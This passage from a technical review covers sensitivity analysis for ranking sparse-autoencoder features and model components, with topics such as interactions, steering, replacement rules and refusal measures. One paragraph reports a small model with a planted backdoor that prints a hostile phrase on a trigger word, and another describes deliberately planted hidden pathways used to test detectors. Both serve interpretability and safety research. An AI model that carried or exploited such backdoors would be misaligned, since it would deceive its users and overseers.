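Their account has a consequence for sensitivity analysis that a small example makes clear. Suppose a main component adds 3 points to a score, and a later component subtracts a third of whatever the main one wrote. The normal score is 2. Removing the main component leaves the later one with nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 and not by 3. Removing the later component alone raises the score by 1. The separate changes sum to −1, but removing both changes the score by −2. With an on/off switch for each component, the score is

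$$Y=3X_1-X_1X_2$$

The product term is an interaction, even though every operation in this network is linear. An analysis that mixes components from different layers will therefore find interactions wherever one component feeds into another. Features at the same layer cannot feed into each other, so interactions among them come from nonlinear steps later in the model or in the behaviour measure.

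Whether compensation is recruited or always present matters little for a ranking, since in both cases the effect of removing one component depends on the others. It matters more for detection, because Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for each component from the intact model alone can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Ahmad and colleagues could, however, partly predict the strength of standing opposition from the model's weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The backups in GPT-2 small are not perfectly dormant, since they already contribute 0.57 logits in the normal run.

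### How nearly SAE features add up

Ma, Mei and Sala's *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* reports the most direct measurements for SAE features. On each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active features at one layer and one token position. They then drew 384 of the 65,536 possible coalitions at random, keeping each feature with probability 1/2 and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They scored each coalition, in most tasks by the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

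They used 256 of the coalitions to fit two simple models of the score. The first-order model has a constant and one coefficient per feature, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs. They tested both models' predictions on the other 128 coalitions.

Their main measure is the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), the share of the score's variance that the best possible model of a given order leaves unexplained:

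$$\mathrm{SAR}_r=\frac{\min_a\,E\big[(Y-a(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $a$ may contain terms for single features and for groups of up to $r$ features. With independent switches, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ equals 1 minus the sum of the first-order Sobol' indices, which is the total share of variance due to interactions. Subtracting the pair indices as well gives $\mathrm{SAR}_2$.

Ma, Mei and Sala prove a formula that ties this residual to ablation effects. If each feature stays in place with probability $p$, then

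$$\mathrm{SAR}_r=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\sum_{|u|>r}\,[p(1-p)]^{|u|}\,\big(E[\Delta_u]\big)^2$$

where $\Delta_u$ extends the ablation effect to a group $u$. For a pair, it is the score with both features present, minus the score with only the first, minus the score with only the second, plus the score with neither. In the earlier example, $Y=(A\text{ or }B)+0.5\,C$, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for A and B. The formula then gives $(1/4)^2\cdot 1$ divided by the variance of 1/4, which is 1/4, the same as the interaction index found before.

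A second theorem limits the errors a model makes when it ranks coalitions. If we weight each pair of coalitions by the squared difference between their scores, the pairs that the best model of order $r$ puts in the wrong order carry at most a share $\mathrm{SAR}_r$ of the total weight. A residual of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the model misorders few pairs whose scores differ widely, although it may often misorder pairs whose scores are nearly equal.

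The experiments covered three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six tasks, including copying a name, subject–verb agreement and recalling facts. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the median estimate of $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the features' separate effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores averaged 0.9782 for the first-order model and 0.9959 for the pairwise model. Adding pairwise terms improved the ranking in all 18 combinations. These terms also did better than the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms, so the improvement was not only due to having more coefficients.

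Residuals this small limit how far a variance-based analysis could change the ranking of features. A feature's total index can exceed its first-order index by at most $\mathrm{SAR}_1$. If $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is 0.04, two features can swap order between the first-order and total rankings only if their first-order indices differ by less than 0.04. This constrains the order less among weaker features than at the top. Sixteen features that share nearly all the variance have an average index of about 0.06, so many of the weaker ones will be within 0.04 of each other.

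To test whether this additivity comes from the SAE's choice of features, Ma, Mei and Sala replaced the 16 feature directions with random rotations of them, which span the same space and have the same sum. The SAE features had the lower median residual in every setting, though in some the two medians were almost equal. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated directions. The median for the rotated directions never exceeded 0.18 in any setting. Much of the additivity therefore seems to come from the remaining layers responding almost linearly to changes of this size, and only part of it from the choice of features.

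The 18 settings all use fairly late layers, and the results are less reassuring at earlier ones. At the earliest layers sampled in the same three models, residuals ranged from 0.11 to 0.32. For fact recall in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. The rotated directions mostly showed the same trend. More computation follows an early layer, which gives features more chances to interact. The residual can also grow with the number of features. In the smaller Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 to 20 features raised it from 0.046 to 0.087 on a number-comparison task.

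The first-order model also differs from one-at-a-time ablation. Its coefficient for a feature estimates the feature's average effect over random states of the other fifteen, and fitting the model took 256 runs. Ablation measures the effect only in the normal run, one of 65,536 possible states. If a backup hides a feature's effect in that state and few others, it will add little to the residual. The study therefore shows that average separate effects nearly suffice to predict the results of removals at late layers, but it does not directly test whether ordinary ablation measures those effects well.

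### Why combined steering is different

The same method gave a very different result for steering. Ma, Mei and Sala took 16 features that other researchers had reported as raising Llama-3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. They switched the steering for each feature on or off in 1,024 combinations, then fitted the models on half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

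| | Removing active features | Combining steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Takes out contributions already present | Adds fixed amounts of new directions |
| Location | One layer, one token position | 16 layers, from 12 to 30 |
| Behaviour measure | Mostly logit differences on one prompt | Accuracy over 1,400 questions |
| First-order residual | 0.015 to 0.082 | 0.642 |
| Rank agreement, first-order | 0.9782 | 0.5874 |
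| Rank agreement, with pairs | 0.9959 | 0.7790 |

Several differences probably contribute, and the experiment changed them all at once. With steering at 16 layers, each intervention changes the input to all the later ones. Steering also pushes the model further from its usual states than removing something already there. In the removal experiments, taking out only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of the nine settings tested, which supports this second explanation.

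How much features appear to interact also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose the right answer trails the leading option by 2 logits, and each of two steering directions narrows the gap by 1.5. Neither changes the answer alone, but together they do, so their effects are additive in logits but not in accuracy. Results by subject suggest that this is important. The steering combinations were identical in all 14 subjects and only the questions differed, yet the first-order residual was 0.22 in engineering and 0.92 in chemistry.

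Adding pairs lowered rank agreement in four of the 14 subjects (economics, engineering, law and mathematics). Each subject had only 100 questions, so accuracy moved in steps of one percentage point, and the 120 extra coefficients may have fitted noise from individual questions.

When an analyst ranks features by removing them at a late layer, the features' separate effects should therefore account for most of their combined effect. When an analyst combines steering directions, those with the largest separate effects may not work best together. Refusal rates based on matching phrases are thresholded, like accuracy, so they may show more interaction than the logit differences in the removal experiments.

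### The best set is not always the top of the ranking

Interactions cause a further problem when the ranking is used to choose a set of features to edit or keep. In the example $Y=(A\text{ or }B)+0.5\,C$, the total index ranks A and B highest. Removing both lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, the most of any pair. But keeping only A and B gives a score of 1, while keeping only A and C gives the full 1.5, because B is redundant once A is present. No single ranking can therefore put the best pair first for both purposes.

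Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the best set directly. They intervene by donor replacement, which gives a component the activation it has on another prompt, such as the same sentence with "he" in place of "she". To motivate this search, they tested whether the effect of replacing two components at once equals the sum of their separate effects, for every pair among 36 attention heads in GPT-2 small and every pair of its 12 MLP layers. Some pairs had a joint effect larger than the sum, and others had a smaller one. They conclude that linear approximations, which earlier work had found adequate for locating components, do not hold in general.

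Part of this non-additivity may come from their gender-bias measure, which is the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations, divided by its normal value, minus 1. If two components act independently and each raises the ratio by 20%, together they raise it by 44%, not 40%. Their effects on the logarithm of the ratio would add exactly. Yan and colleagues report that the measure grows roughly exponentially as they replace more MLP neurons, as it would if the effects added on a log scale. An analyst who finds strong interactions in a ratio should repeat the test on its logarithm.

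Their search gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal activation with the replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once to increase the behaviour measure. Two penalties grow during the search, one pushing the weights towards zero and the other discouraging intermediate values. The search stops when at most the desired number of components have weights above 0.5.

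Yan and colleagues compared this gradient search with picking the $k$ components that have the largest individual effects (top-$k$), and with a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever component helps most. On the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, using the WinoGender gender-bias prompts, the gradient search took 1.56 minutes and was 1.76 times as fast as top-$k$ and 229 times as fast as greedy search. With 20% of the heads selected, its set scored 0.218, compared with 0.201 for top-$k$ and 0.224 for greedy search. On GPT-2 small, top-$k$ was faster than the gradient search and scored only slightly lower.

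A ranking can fail badly, as it did on Llama-3.2-1B. When Yan and colleagues enlarged the selected set from 10% to 40% of the heads on WinoGender, the top-ranked set's score fell from 0.450 to 0.366, while the score of the set found by gradient search rose from 0.366 to 2.449. The search does not always win, since the ranking found the better set at 10%. The search may also stop at a local optimum, its penalties need tuning, and it doesn't show how much each head in the set contributes. It is better suited to editing a model than to finding out which features matter.

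### Interactions inside the dictionary

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure of feature interaction that needs no coalitions, which avoids running hundreds of them. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. For each neuron in an MLP layer, the measure finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and counts the contributions of all the other features as interaction.

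In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature supplied only 30% of the total feature input to a typical neuron. Keeping just that feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's performance. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on features sharing a neuron raised this to about 60%. These results show that features in ordinary dictionaries routinely feed into the same neurons, where they could interact. They may not interact enough to affect behaviour, though, because a neuron that stays within the linear part of its response only adds its inputs.

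The same study also tested a case more directly relevant to safety, a version of the model with a planted backdoor that made it print a hostile phrase when a trigger word appeared. The trigger had a higher interaction score than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on text containing it. If this held in larger models, interactions could matter most for rare behaviours that ordinary prompts do not reveal, but the evidence so far comes from one artificial backdoor in a very small model.

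*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) builds feature interactions into the dictionary. Its decoder adds terms for products of two or three feature strengths, so that "star" and "coffee" together can contribute a direction for Starbucks that neither supplies alone. Of about 50 million pairs among 10,000 features in GPT-2 small, 292,361 (about 0.6%) had a non-negligible interaction. The strength of these interactions was almost unrelated to how often the features occurred together (correlation 0.06).

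PolySAE's product terms describe how to rebuild an activation, not how the later layers respond to it, so they don't show whether interactions in behaviour are equally rare. They also left the reconstruction error about the same as in an ordinary SAE. If interactions in behaviour were that rare, an analyst could test a short list of pairs and ignore the rest. PolySAE might suggest pairs for that list, but the analyst would still need to test whether they interact in behaviour.

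### A pilot test

The design used by Ma, Mei and Sala works well as a pilot for a larger analysis, with a few additions.

1. Fix the layer, the method of removal, the behaviour measure and about 50 prompts, all as in the planned analysis. On each prompt, take the 16 most active features.
2. Run the model normally, then remove each feature alone, then run 384 random coalitions in which each feature stays with probability 1/2.
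3. Fit the first-order and pairwise models to 256 coalitions. On the other 128, calculate each model's squared error as a share of the variance, and its rank correlation with the measured scores.
4. Predict the same 128 scores from ablation alone, by taking the normal score and subtracting the separate effect of every removed feature.
5. Remove the few highest-ranked features together and ablate the remaining candidates again, including some at later layers. A large growth in a candidate's effect suggests a backup.

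The first four steps take 401 runs per prompt, about 2% of the 18,000 that the standard sampling design would take for 16 features with $N=1{,}000$. Cutting the number of coalitions further is risky, because when Ma, Mei and Sala fitted their models to 160 coalitions, including pairs improved the ranking in only 9 of 18 settings, but in all 18 with 224 or more. A longer list of features needs more runs, since 30 features have 435 pairs.

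Two checks guard against false interactions. Replacing the behaviour measure with a linear function of the edited activation should give a first-order residual of practically zero, and anything larger points to a mistake in the code. If the model's answers involve random sampling, the analyst should repeat some coalitions with different random seeds, because variation between repeats inflates the residual just as interaction does.

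The residual has no established cut-off, so comparing the predictions is more useful than any single number. If ablation alone predicts the coalitions about as well as the fitted models do, and the residual is a few percent, one-at-a-time ablation is enough for the top of the ranking unless the second round of ablation in step 5 reveals backups.

If the first-order model predicts well but ablation does not, the normal run is an unrepresentative starting point. The fitted coefficients then give a better ranking without further model runs, because each one estimates a feature's average effect. Squaring a coefficient and dividing by $4\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the feature's first-order index.

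If only the pairwise model predicts well, its coefficients show which features interact. The analyst can also use it to score all 65,536 coalitions without running the language model, then check the most promising few.

If neither model predicts well and the two checks find no fault, the analyst should look for a threshold or a ratio in the behaviour measure and repeat the test on logits or logarithms. A residual that is still large after this change is the strongest reason to run a full variance-based analysis, because total indices include interactions of every order without requiring a model of their form.

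## Choosing how the features are varied

A full variance-based analysis needs a perturbation distribution, the rule for how often each feature changes and what replaces it. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite rankings of the same features.

### How often to remove each feature

The simplest rule keeps each feature with probability $p$ and removes it otherwise. The total index is then

$$T_i=\frac{p(1-p)\,E[\Delta_i^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

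where $\Delta_i$ is again the output with feature $i$ present minus the output without it. If $p$ is the same for all features, their order depends only on the average of $\Delta_i^2$. That average itself depends on $p$, which determines how many other features are missing at the same time.

In the example $Y=(A\text{ or }B)+0.5\,C$, removing A changes $Y$ only if B is missing, which happens with probability $1-p$. The average squared effect of A is therefore $1-p$, while C's is always 0.25, so A outranks C only when $p$ is below 0.75.

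| Keep probability | Total index of A (same for B) | Total index of C | First-order index of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

C takes part in no interaction, so its first-order index equals its total index. A and C swap places at a keep probability of 0.5 by first-order index and 0.75 by total index, so the two indices rank A and C differently at any keep probability in between.

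All of these rankings are valid. As $p$ approaches 1, nearly every comparison starts from the normal run, and the ranking approaches the one from ablating features one at a time. As $p$ approaches 0, the ranking approaches the one from restoring features one at a time.

A high keep probability suits someone who plans to edit one or two features of an otherwise normal model. A keep probability of 1/2 is better for finding features that can substitute for each other, because both members of such a pair are missing in a quarter of the runs, compared with one run in 400 at 0.95. A low keep probability suits a search for a small set of features that can produce the behaviour without the others.

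The right keep probability $p$ also depends on the number of active features. With 80 active features, $p = 0.95$ removes four per run on average, and $p = 0.5$ removes 40. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), which estimates the effects of a network's components from random removals, warns that removing too many can leave a model that no longer represents the original. It is probably best to decide first how many features the model can lose and still answer coherently, then calculate $p$ from that number.

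If there is enough compute, running the analysis at two keep probabilities gives information about how features interact that a single one can't. "A or B" and "A and B" have identical indices when the keep probability $p$ is 1/2. But the average squared effect of A is $1-p$ under the "or" rule and $p$ under the "and" rule, so lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the first from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the second from 0.9 to 0.5. If a feature's effect grows when other features are removed more often, it probably has a backup. If its effect shrinks, it probably depends on another feature.

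### What to put in a feature's place

Removal sets a feature's strength to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model component, since nothing makes it neutral. An attention head, for example, may have a large output on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that output. The objection is weaker for an SAE feature, which is zero on most tokens. The main alternatives to removal measure somewhat different things.

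| Rule | Question it answers | When the result is unlike a normal activation |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Does the behaviour need this feature? | Many features are missing, or the feature was cancelling another |
| Set to its mean | Does the feature's variation between prompts matter? | The mean is a value the feature seldom takes |
| Multiply by a random factor | How much does the feature's strength matter? | The factor is large, or strengths that normally go together diverge |
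| Replace from a random prompt | Does it matter which prompt the value came from? | The new value does not fit the rest of the activation |
| Replace from a closely matched prompt | Does the feature matter beyond what the others already determine? | The match is poor |

Zero and mean replacement sometimes give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both methods to the neurons most involved in a grammatical task and compared the resulting losses in accuracy. The correlation was 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, whose mean activations are almost zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often further from zero. An analyst can check the means before running any interventions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the component with a constant optimised to minimise the model's loss of performance.

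Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small under four replacement rules. When they ranked heads by ablating each one separately, a backup ranked above a non-backup 60% of the time with zeroing, 69% with values from random prompts, 70% with matched random noise and 75% with the mean. Their two-stage method, which first removes the main heads, scored 94% to 97% under all four rules. Removing the main heads first therefore improved the search more than changing what replaced the head under test.

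Scaling each feature by a random factor suits questions of degree, such as whether the model would still refuse if its harm feature were somewhat weaker. A narrow range of factors keeps the model close to normal but can hide redundancy. Suppose the "A or B" part of the example is $\min(1, A+B)$, with each strength normally 1. If the strengths vary uniformly between 0.5 and 1, the sum never falls below 1, so A and B have total indices of 0 and C has an index of 1. If they vary between 0 and 1, A and B each have an index of about 0.44 and C has 0.27. Factors above 1 test the effect of amplifying a feature rather than removing it, and can take it far outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments with factors of up to 15.

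With donor replacement, the result depends on how different the donor prompt is. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of putting the donor's activation for an attention head into the normal run with the effect of putting the normal activation into the donor's run. The two effects differ by exactly the interaction between that head and everything else that changes with the prompt. The size of this interaction is at most the product of how far the head's output moves, how far the rest moves and how sharply the model's output curves in between.

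Components show little interaction when the donor is close to the original input. In GPT-2 small, when the donor differed only in one singular or plural word, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. With more distant donors, the correlation was 0.509 on the task of completing a sentence with a name and 0.10 on a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. A small interaction measured with close donors does not show that the components act separately under larger changes.

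Removing one SAE feature can break a cancellation between several. In many models, a few extremely large activations cause a single direction to account for most of the variance in the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with different random initialisations on the same GPT-2 activations. Each SAE reconstructed that direction from a different group of features, whose contributions in other directions cancelled out. Zeroing one of these features does a lot of damage, so they dominated the ablation ranking. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

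The replacement rule made a large difference. When Delisle and Tan redrew each feature's strength from its own distribution at every token, 4.0% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a counterpart in another SAE. That share rose to 83.0% when they drew only nonzero values, and only where the feature was active. The second rule is not reliable, though, since it gave 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. For an existing SAE, dropping candidates that point even slightly along the dominant direction (a squared cosine of at least 0.01) worked more consistently. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use and raised the share with a counterpart to between 77.5% and 96%. The two Gemma models they tested hardly had the problem.

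In a joint analysis, a cancelling pair would follow an exclusive-or rule, because a contribution is left unbalanced only when exactly one of the two features is removed. Both features would have a high total index and a low first-order index, and an analyst could easily mistake this by-product of SAE training for an interaction in how the model decides.

### Features that fire together

All these rules set each feature independently, but features in a real model are correlated. For example, a feature for San Francisco and one for the Golden Gate Bridge will often fire on the same text. An analyst might therefore prefer to run the model on many prompts without changing any features, then divide the natural variance in its behaviour among the features.

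There is no unique way to divide that variance among the features. Suppose features A and B are always on together, and the model refuses exactly when they are on. Then $Y=A$, $Y=B$, $Y=(A+B)/2$ and $Y=AB$ all fit the data equally well, but they give A anything from all the credit to none. When features depend on each other, the terms of the decomposition can also be correlated, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) points out.

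Requiring each term to be uncorrelated with the terms for smaller groups of the same features can make the decomposition unique again. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), this version has no closed formula, and computing it is a difficult open problem. The uniqueness theorem also requires every combination of feature values to have some minimum probability density. This condition fails if some features always fire together or never fire together.

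Independent random masks avoid the problem because the analyst creates the variation. The decomposition is then unique, but it describes how the model responds to interventions. A harm feature with a total index of 0.5 need not account for half of the variation in refusals across real conversations, because it might be inactive in nearly all of them.

Several methods accept dependent inputs instead. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) uses four indices per input: a first-order and a total index, each calculated with and without the input's influence through its correlation with other inputs. Suppose refusal depends only on feature B, and B equals A plus independent noise with a third of A's variance. With correlation included, A's first-order and total indices are both 0.75, and B's are both 1. Without it, A's are both 0 and B's are both 0.25.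 Comparing them shows that A predicts refusals but has no effect of its own.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) takes a simpler approach and replaces the variance of each term with its covariance with the output. These covariances can be negative, so they are not shares of the variance in the ordinary sense. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, measure statistical dependence between inputs and output instead of using variance. A feature that merely fires alongside an important one may also score well, because dependence is a measure of association.

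*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the dependent inputs as functions of independent noise terms and divides the output's uncertainty among those terms. The method requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. SAE features at one layer have common causes in earlier layers, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

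Conditional replacement is the most practical of these approaches for a network. The analyst redraws one feature from the values it takes when the other features have their current values. In practice, these values come from prompts that closely resemble the current one. This keeps the model close to states it could enter by itself. Averaging the squared changes in output and dividing by twice the output variance gives the total index without correlation, the last of the four indices that Bénesse and colleagues use.

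Like ordinary ablation, conditional replacement underrates redundant features. Suppose the model refuses if A or B is on, each is on half of the time, and they agree on 90% of prompts. Under independent switching, each has a total index of 0.67. Under conditional replacement, each has an index of 0.18, which falls to 0.02 if they agree on 99% of prompts, even though together they fully determine whether the model refuses. The index is low because a feature that the others almost determine hardly changes when the analyst redraws it. To find redundant features, the analyst has to break their correlation, which puts the model into unusual states.

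### States the model does not normally enter

Grant and colleagues use a geometric argument to show why varying features independently takes activations off-manifold. If a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$, the points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r,r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, where every combination of individually normal values is also normal. Features that exclude or require one another do not fill such a box.

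They also found that several common interventions on language models moved activations away from their natural distribution, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction without removing any feature. This is a reason to subtract features from the original activation and leave the reconstruction error in place.

An off-manifold activation does not by itself invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the directions in which the activation is unusual don't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. The intervention may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that plays no part in normal behaviour.

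An activation's distance from normal activations is a poor way to tell whether an intervention succeeded through a hidden pathway or a genuine one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions depended on them. They scored each detector by how often it rated a success through a hidden pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest normal activation scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means that successes through hidden pathways were, if anything, closer to normal.

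Their alternative reruns the intervention while holding each later neuron within its range on normal prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

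In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement when an optimised search could not use the directions that normally carry the information. Random masks are not optimised to produce a particular answer, so they are less likely to trigger such pathways, but Liu and Chen did not test random removal of SAE features. An analyst could apply their check to a sample of masked runs, particularly those with the most features removed.

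### Replacing one block at a time

Guo and colleagues put two of these rules side by side in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They treated each layer's attention and MLP as separate blocks, 24 in the first model and 56 in the second, and changed one block's output at the position where the model answers. The behaviour measure was the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. They used three tasks (recalling facts, completing a sentence with the right name, and continuing a repeated sequence), with 500 pairs of prompts for each. The donor came from the ten prompts most similar in their logit gap and in how much each layer contributed to the output. For each block $g$ they computed

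$$T_{\text{swap}}(g)=\frac{E[(Y-Y_{\text{swap},g})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_{\text{zero}}(g)=\frac{E[(Y-Y_{\text{zero},g})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

They interpret a higher score for replacement than for zeroing as a sign that the block carries information about the prompt. A higher score for zeroing suggests that the rest of the model depends on the block's output regardless of the prompt.

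On fact recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP scored 0.181 under replacement, 2.31 times its score under zeroing. If a block's effect on the output is linear and averages zero, zeroing changes the output by one random quantity, while replacement changes it by the difference between two, which has up to twice the variance. A ratio of 2 can therefore arise without wrong information being especially harmful, and 2.31 is only slightly higher. The first MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B is better evidence of such harm, with a ratio of 5.37, although the first attention block had the largest replacement score in that model.

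The first MLP's rise to 1st of 24, from between 9th and 13th by standard scores, has a similar explanation. One of those standard scores also zeroes the block, but when Guo and colleagues scored zeroing by squared change, the first MLP came first again, as it did with mean replacement. The standard zeroing score appears to average the drop in the logit gap without squaring it, so rises in the gap on some prompts offset drops on others. Squaring therefore probably explains more of the difference in rank than the choice between replacement and zeroing.

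The choice of donor affected what the score measured. In a separate set of prompts, the first MLP scored 0.214 when the donor had a different subject and a different relation (such as "is a citizen of"), 0.172 when only the subject was the same, and 0.081 when only the relation was the same. The tenth layer's attention showed the reverse pattern, falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same. Comparing scores across donors therefore helps identify what kind of information a block carries, which zeroing cannot do.

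Guo and colleagues also bound the gap between their score $T_g$ and the ideal Sobol' total index $T_g^{*}$:

$$|T_g-T_g^{*}|\le\frac{16B\,\varepsilon_{\text{int}}+3\,\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}}{v_0}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $v_0$ is a lower limit on its variance in the ideal analysis. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ measures how far the swap is from a true redraw of the block, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$ measures how far the blocks are from independent. Better donors reduce only $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$. The bound is also loose. With logit gaps of up to 10, a variance of 4 and a swap error of only 0.05 logits, the bound is already 2, which does not constrain an index between 0 and 1.

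In GPT-2 small, 3 of the 72 combinations of block and task scored above 1, the threshold for the off-manifold warning. All 3 were in the first layer. In one of them, the correct continuation fell from 1st to 3,408th among the model's predictions.

The warning catches only severe failures. Replacing the first MLP's output with random noise gave 0.101, and using donors from a different task gave 0.196, both far below 1. The warning can also trigger when the new activation is natural. If the normal logit gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, a change of 1 logit on every prompt gives a score of 2.

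As a practical test, Guo and colleagues kept the top-ranked blocks of GPT-2 small and zeroed the others at the answer position. The table gives accuracy on fact recall, followed by the share of the normal logit gap that remained. The intact model's accuracy was 91.2%.

| Blocks kept | Ranked by replacement | Ranked by zeroing | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0%, 78.5% | 57.4%, 26.4% | 59.5%, 26.7% |
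| 4 | 75.4%, 50.2% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 63.1%, 35.6% |
| 8 | 81.6%, 76.4% | 81.4%, 63.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

With two blocks, the replacement ranking's accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 6.6 to 18.6), but the zeroing ranking was a weak baseline, slightly worse than a random pair. With four blocks, the zeroing ranking had the higher accuracy. Going from two blocks to four under the replacement ranking also reduced the remaining logit gap from 78.5% to 50.2%. The added blocks may have pushed the model away from the right answer or interacted badly with the first two. A squared score computed for each block separately can't show either effect.

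This is a replacement study on a Sobol'-like scale, not a full Sobol' analysis. The other blocks start in the states that the prompts produce, so an interaction shows up only if the prompts already expose it. Later blocks also respond to the swap, whereas the ideal index treats their outputs as separate inputs and holds them fixed. When Guo and colleagues held the late blocks at their normal outputs, 82% of the squared change from swapping the first MLP disappeared, which would reduce its score from 0.18 to roughly 0.03. $T_{\text{zero}}$ is a rescaled ablation effect, not a share of variance, because zeroing is not a redraw.

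Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that such single changes can miss an interaction between components. Suppose a component with output $a$ feeds another whose output is normally $b=ma+c$, and let $a_0$ be the normal value of $a$. Changing the first output preserves the relation $b=ma+c$, while changing the second leaves $a$ at $a_0$. The product $(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$ is zero in both cases, so an interaction of this form has no effect on the results, however strong it is.

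Real components do not follow the line exactly, but an interaction between them can still be missed. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found that an interaction of this form was over ten times larger, in mean square, when they changed both components together. Such an interaction may still be unimportant for behaviour. When they directly tested one well-known connection in GPT-2 small, changing the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

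Donor replacement can become a proper Sobol' analysis if the analyst treats switches, rather than activations, as the inputs. Each block has a switch that, when on, lets the block compute its output from whatever it receives and, when off, replaces that output with the one recorded on the donor prompt. Setting the switches independently at random makes the decomposition unique, and later blocks can respond to changes in earlier ones without breaking any assumption. If all the switches in a run use the same donor, each state mixes two prompts rather than 24.

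The same design works for SAE features, but the donors have to be chosen more carefully. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens is zero in 99% of random donors, so replacing its value with one from a random prompt is almost the same as removing it. Replacement becomes a distinct test from removal when many of the candidate features are active in the donors, at different strengths.

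## Choosing the measure of behaviour

The analysis needs a single number from each run to measure behaviour, and the choice of measure can change the ranking. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a fact-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL in which the last token of the subject had a relative effect of 4.33 when measured by probability but 1.22 by logit difference.

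### Four candidates

| Measure | What a run yields | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference between two answers | A continuous value, without generating text | Everything except the two answers |
| Probability of a fixed continuation | A value from 0 to 1, without generating text | Other wordings, and changes close to 0 or 1 |
| Classifier's or judge model's score | A grade for the text the model wrote | Precision, through sampling noise and grading errors |
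| Yes/no flag for an unsafe act | 0 or 1 | Near misses |

For refusal, the logit difference might be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" as the first word of the response. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends this kind of measure because the effects of components roughly add up in logits and the difference doesn't change when something raises both logits equally. However, if the model normally favours "Sorry" by 6 logits, an intervention that makes it incoherent may shrink the gap to 0, which looks like a large drop in refusal.

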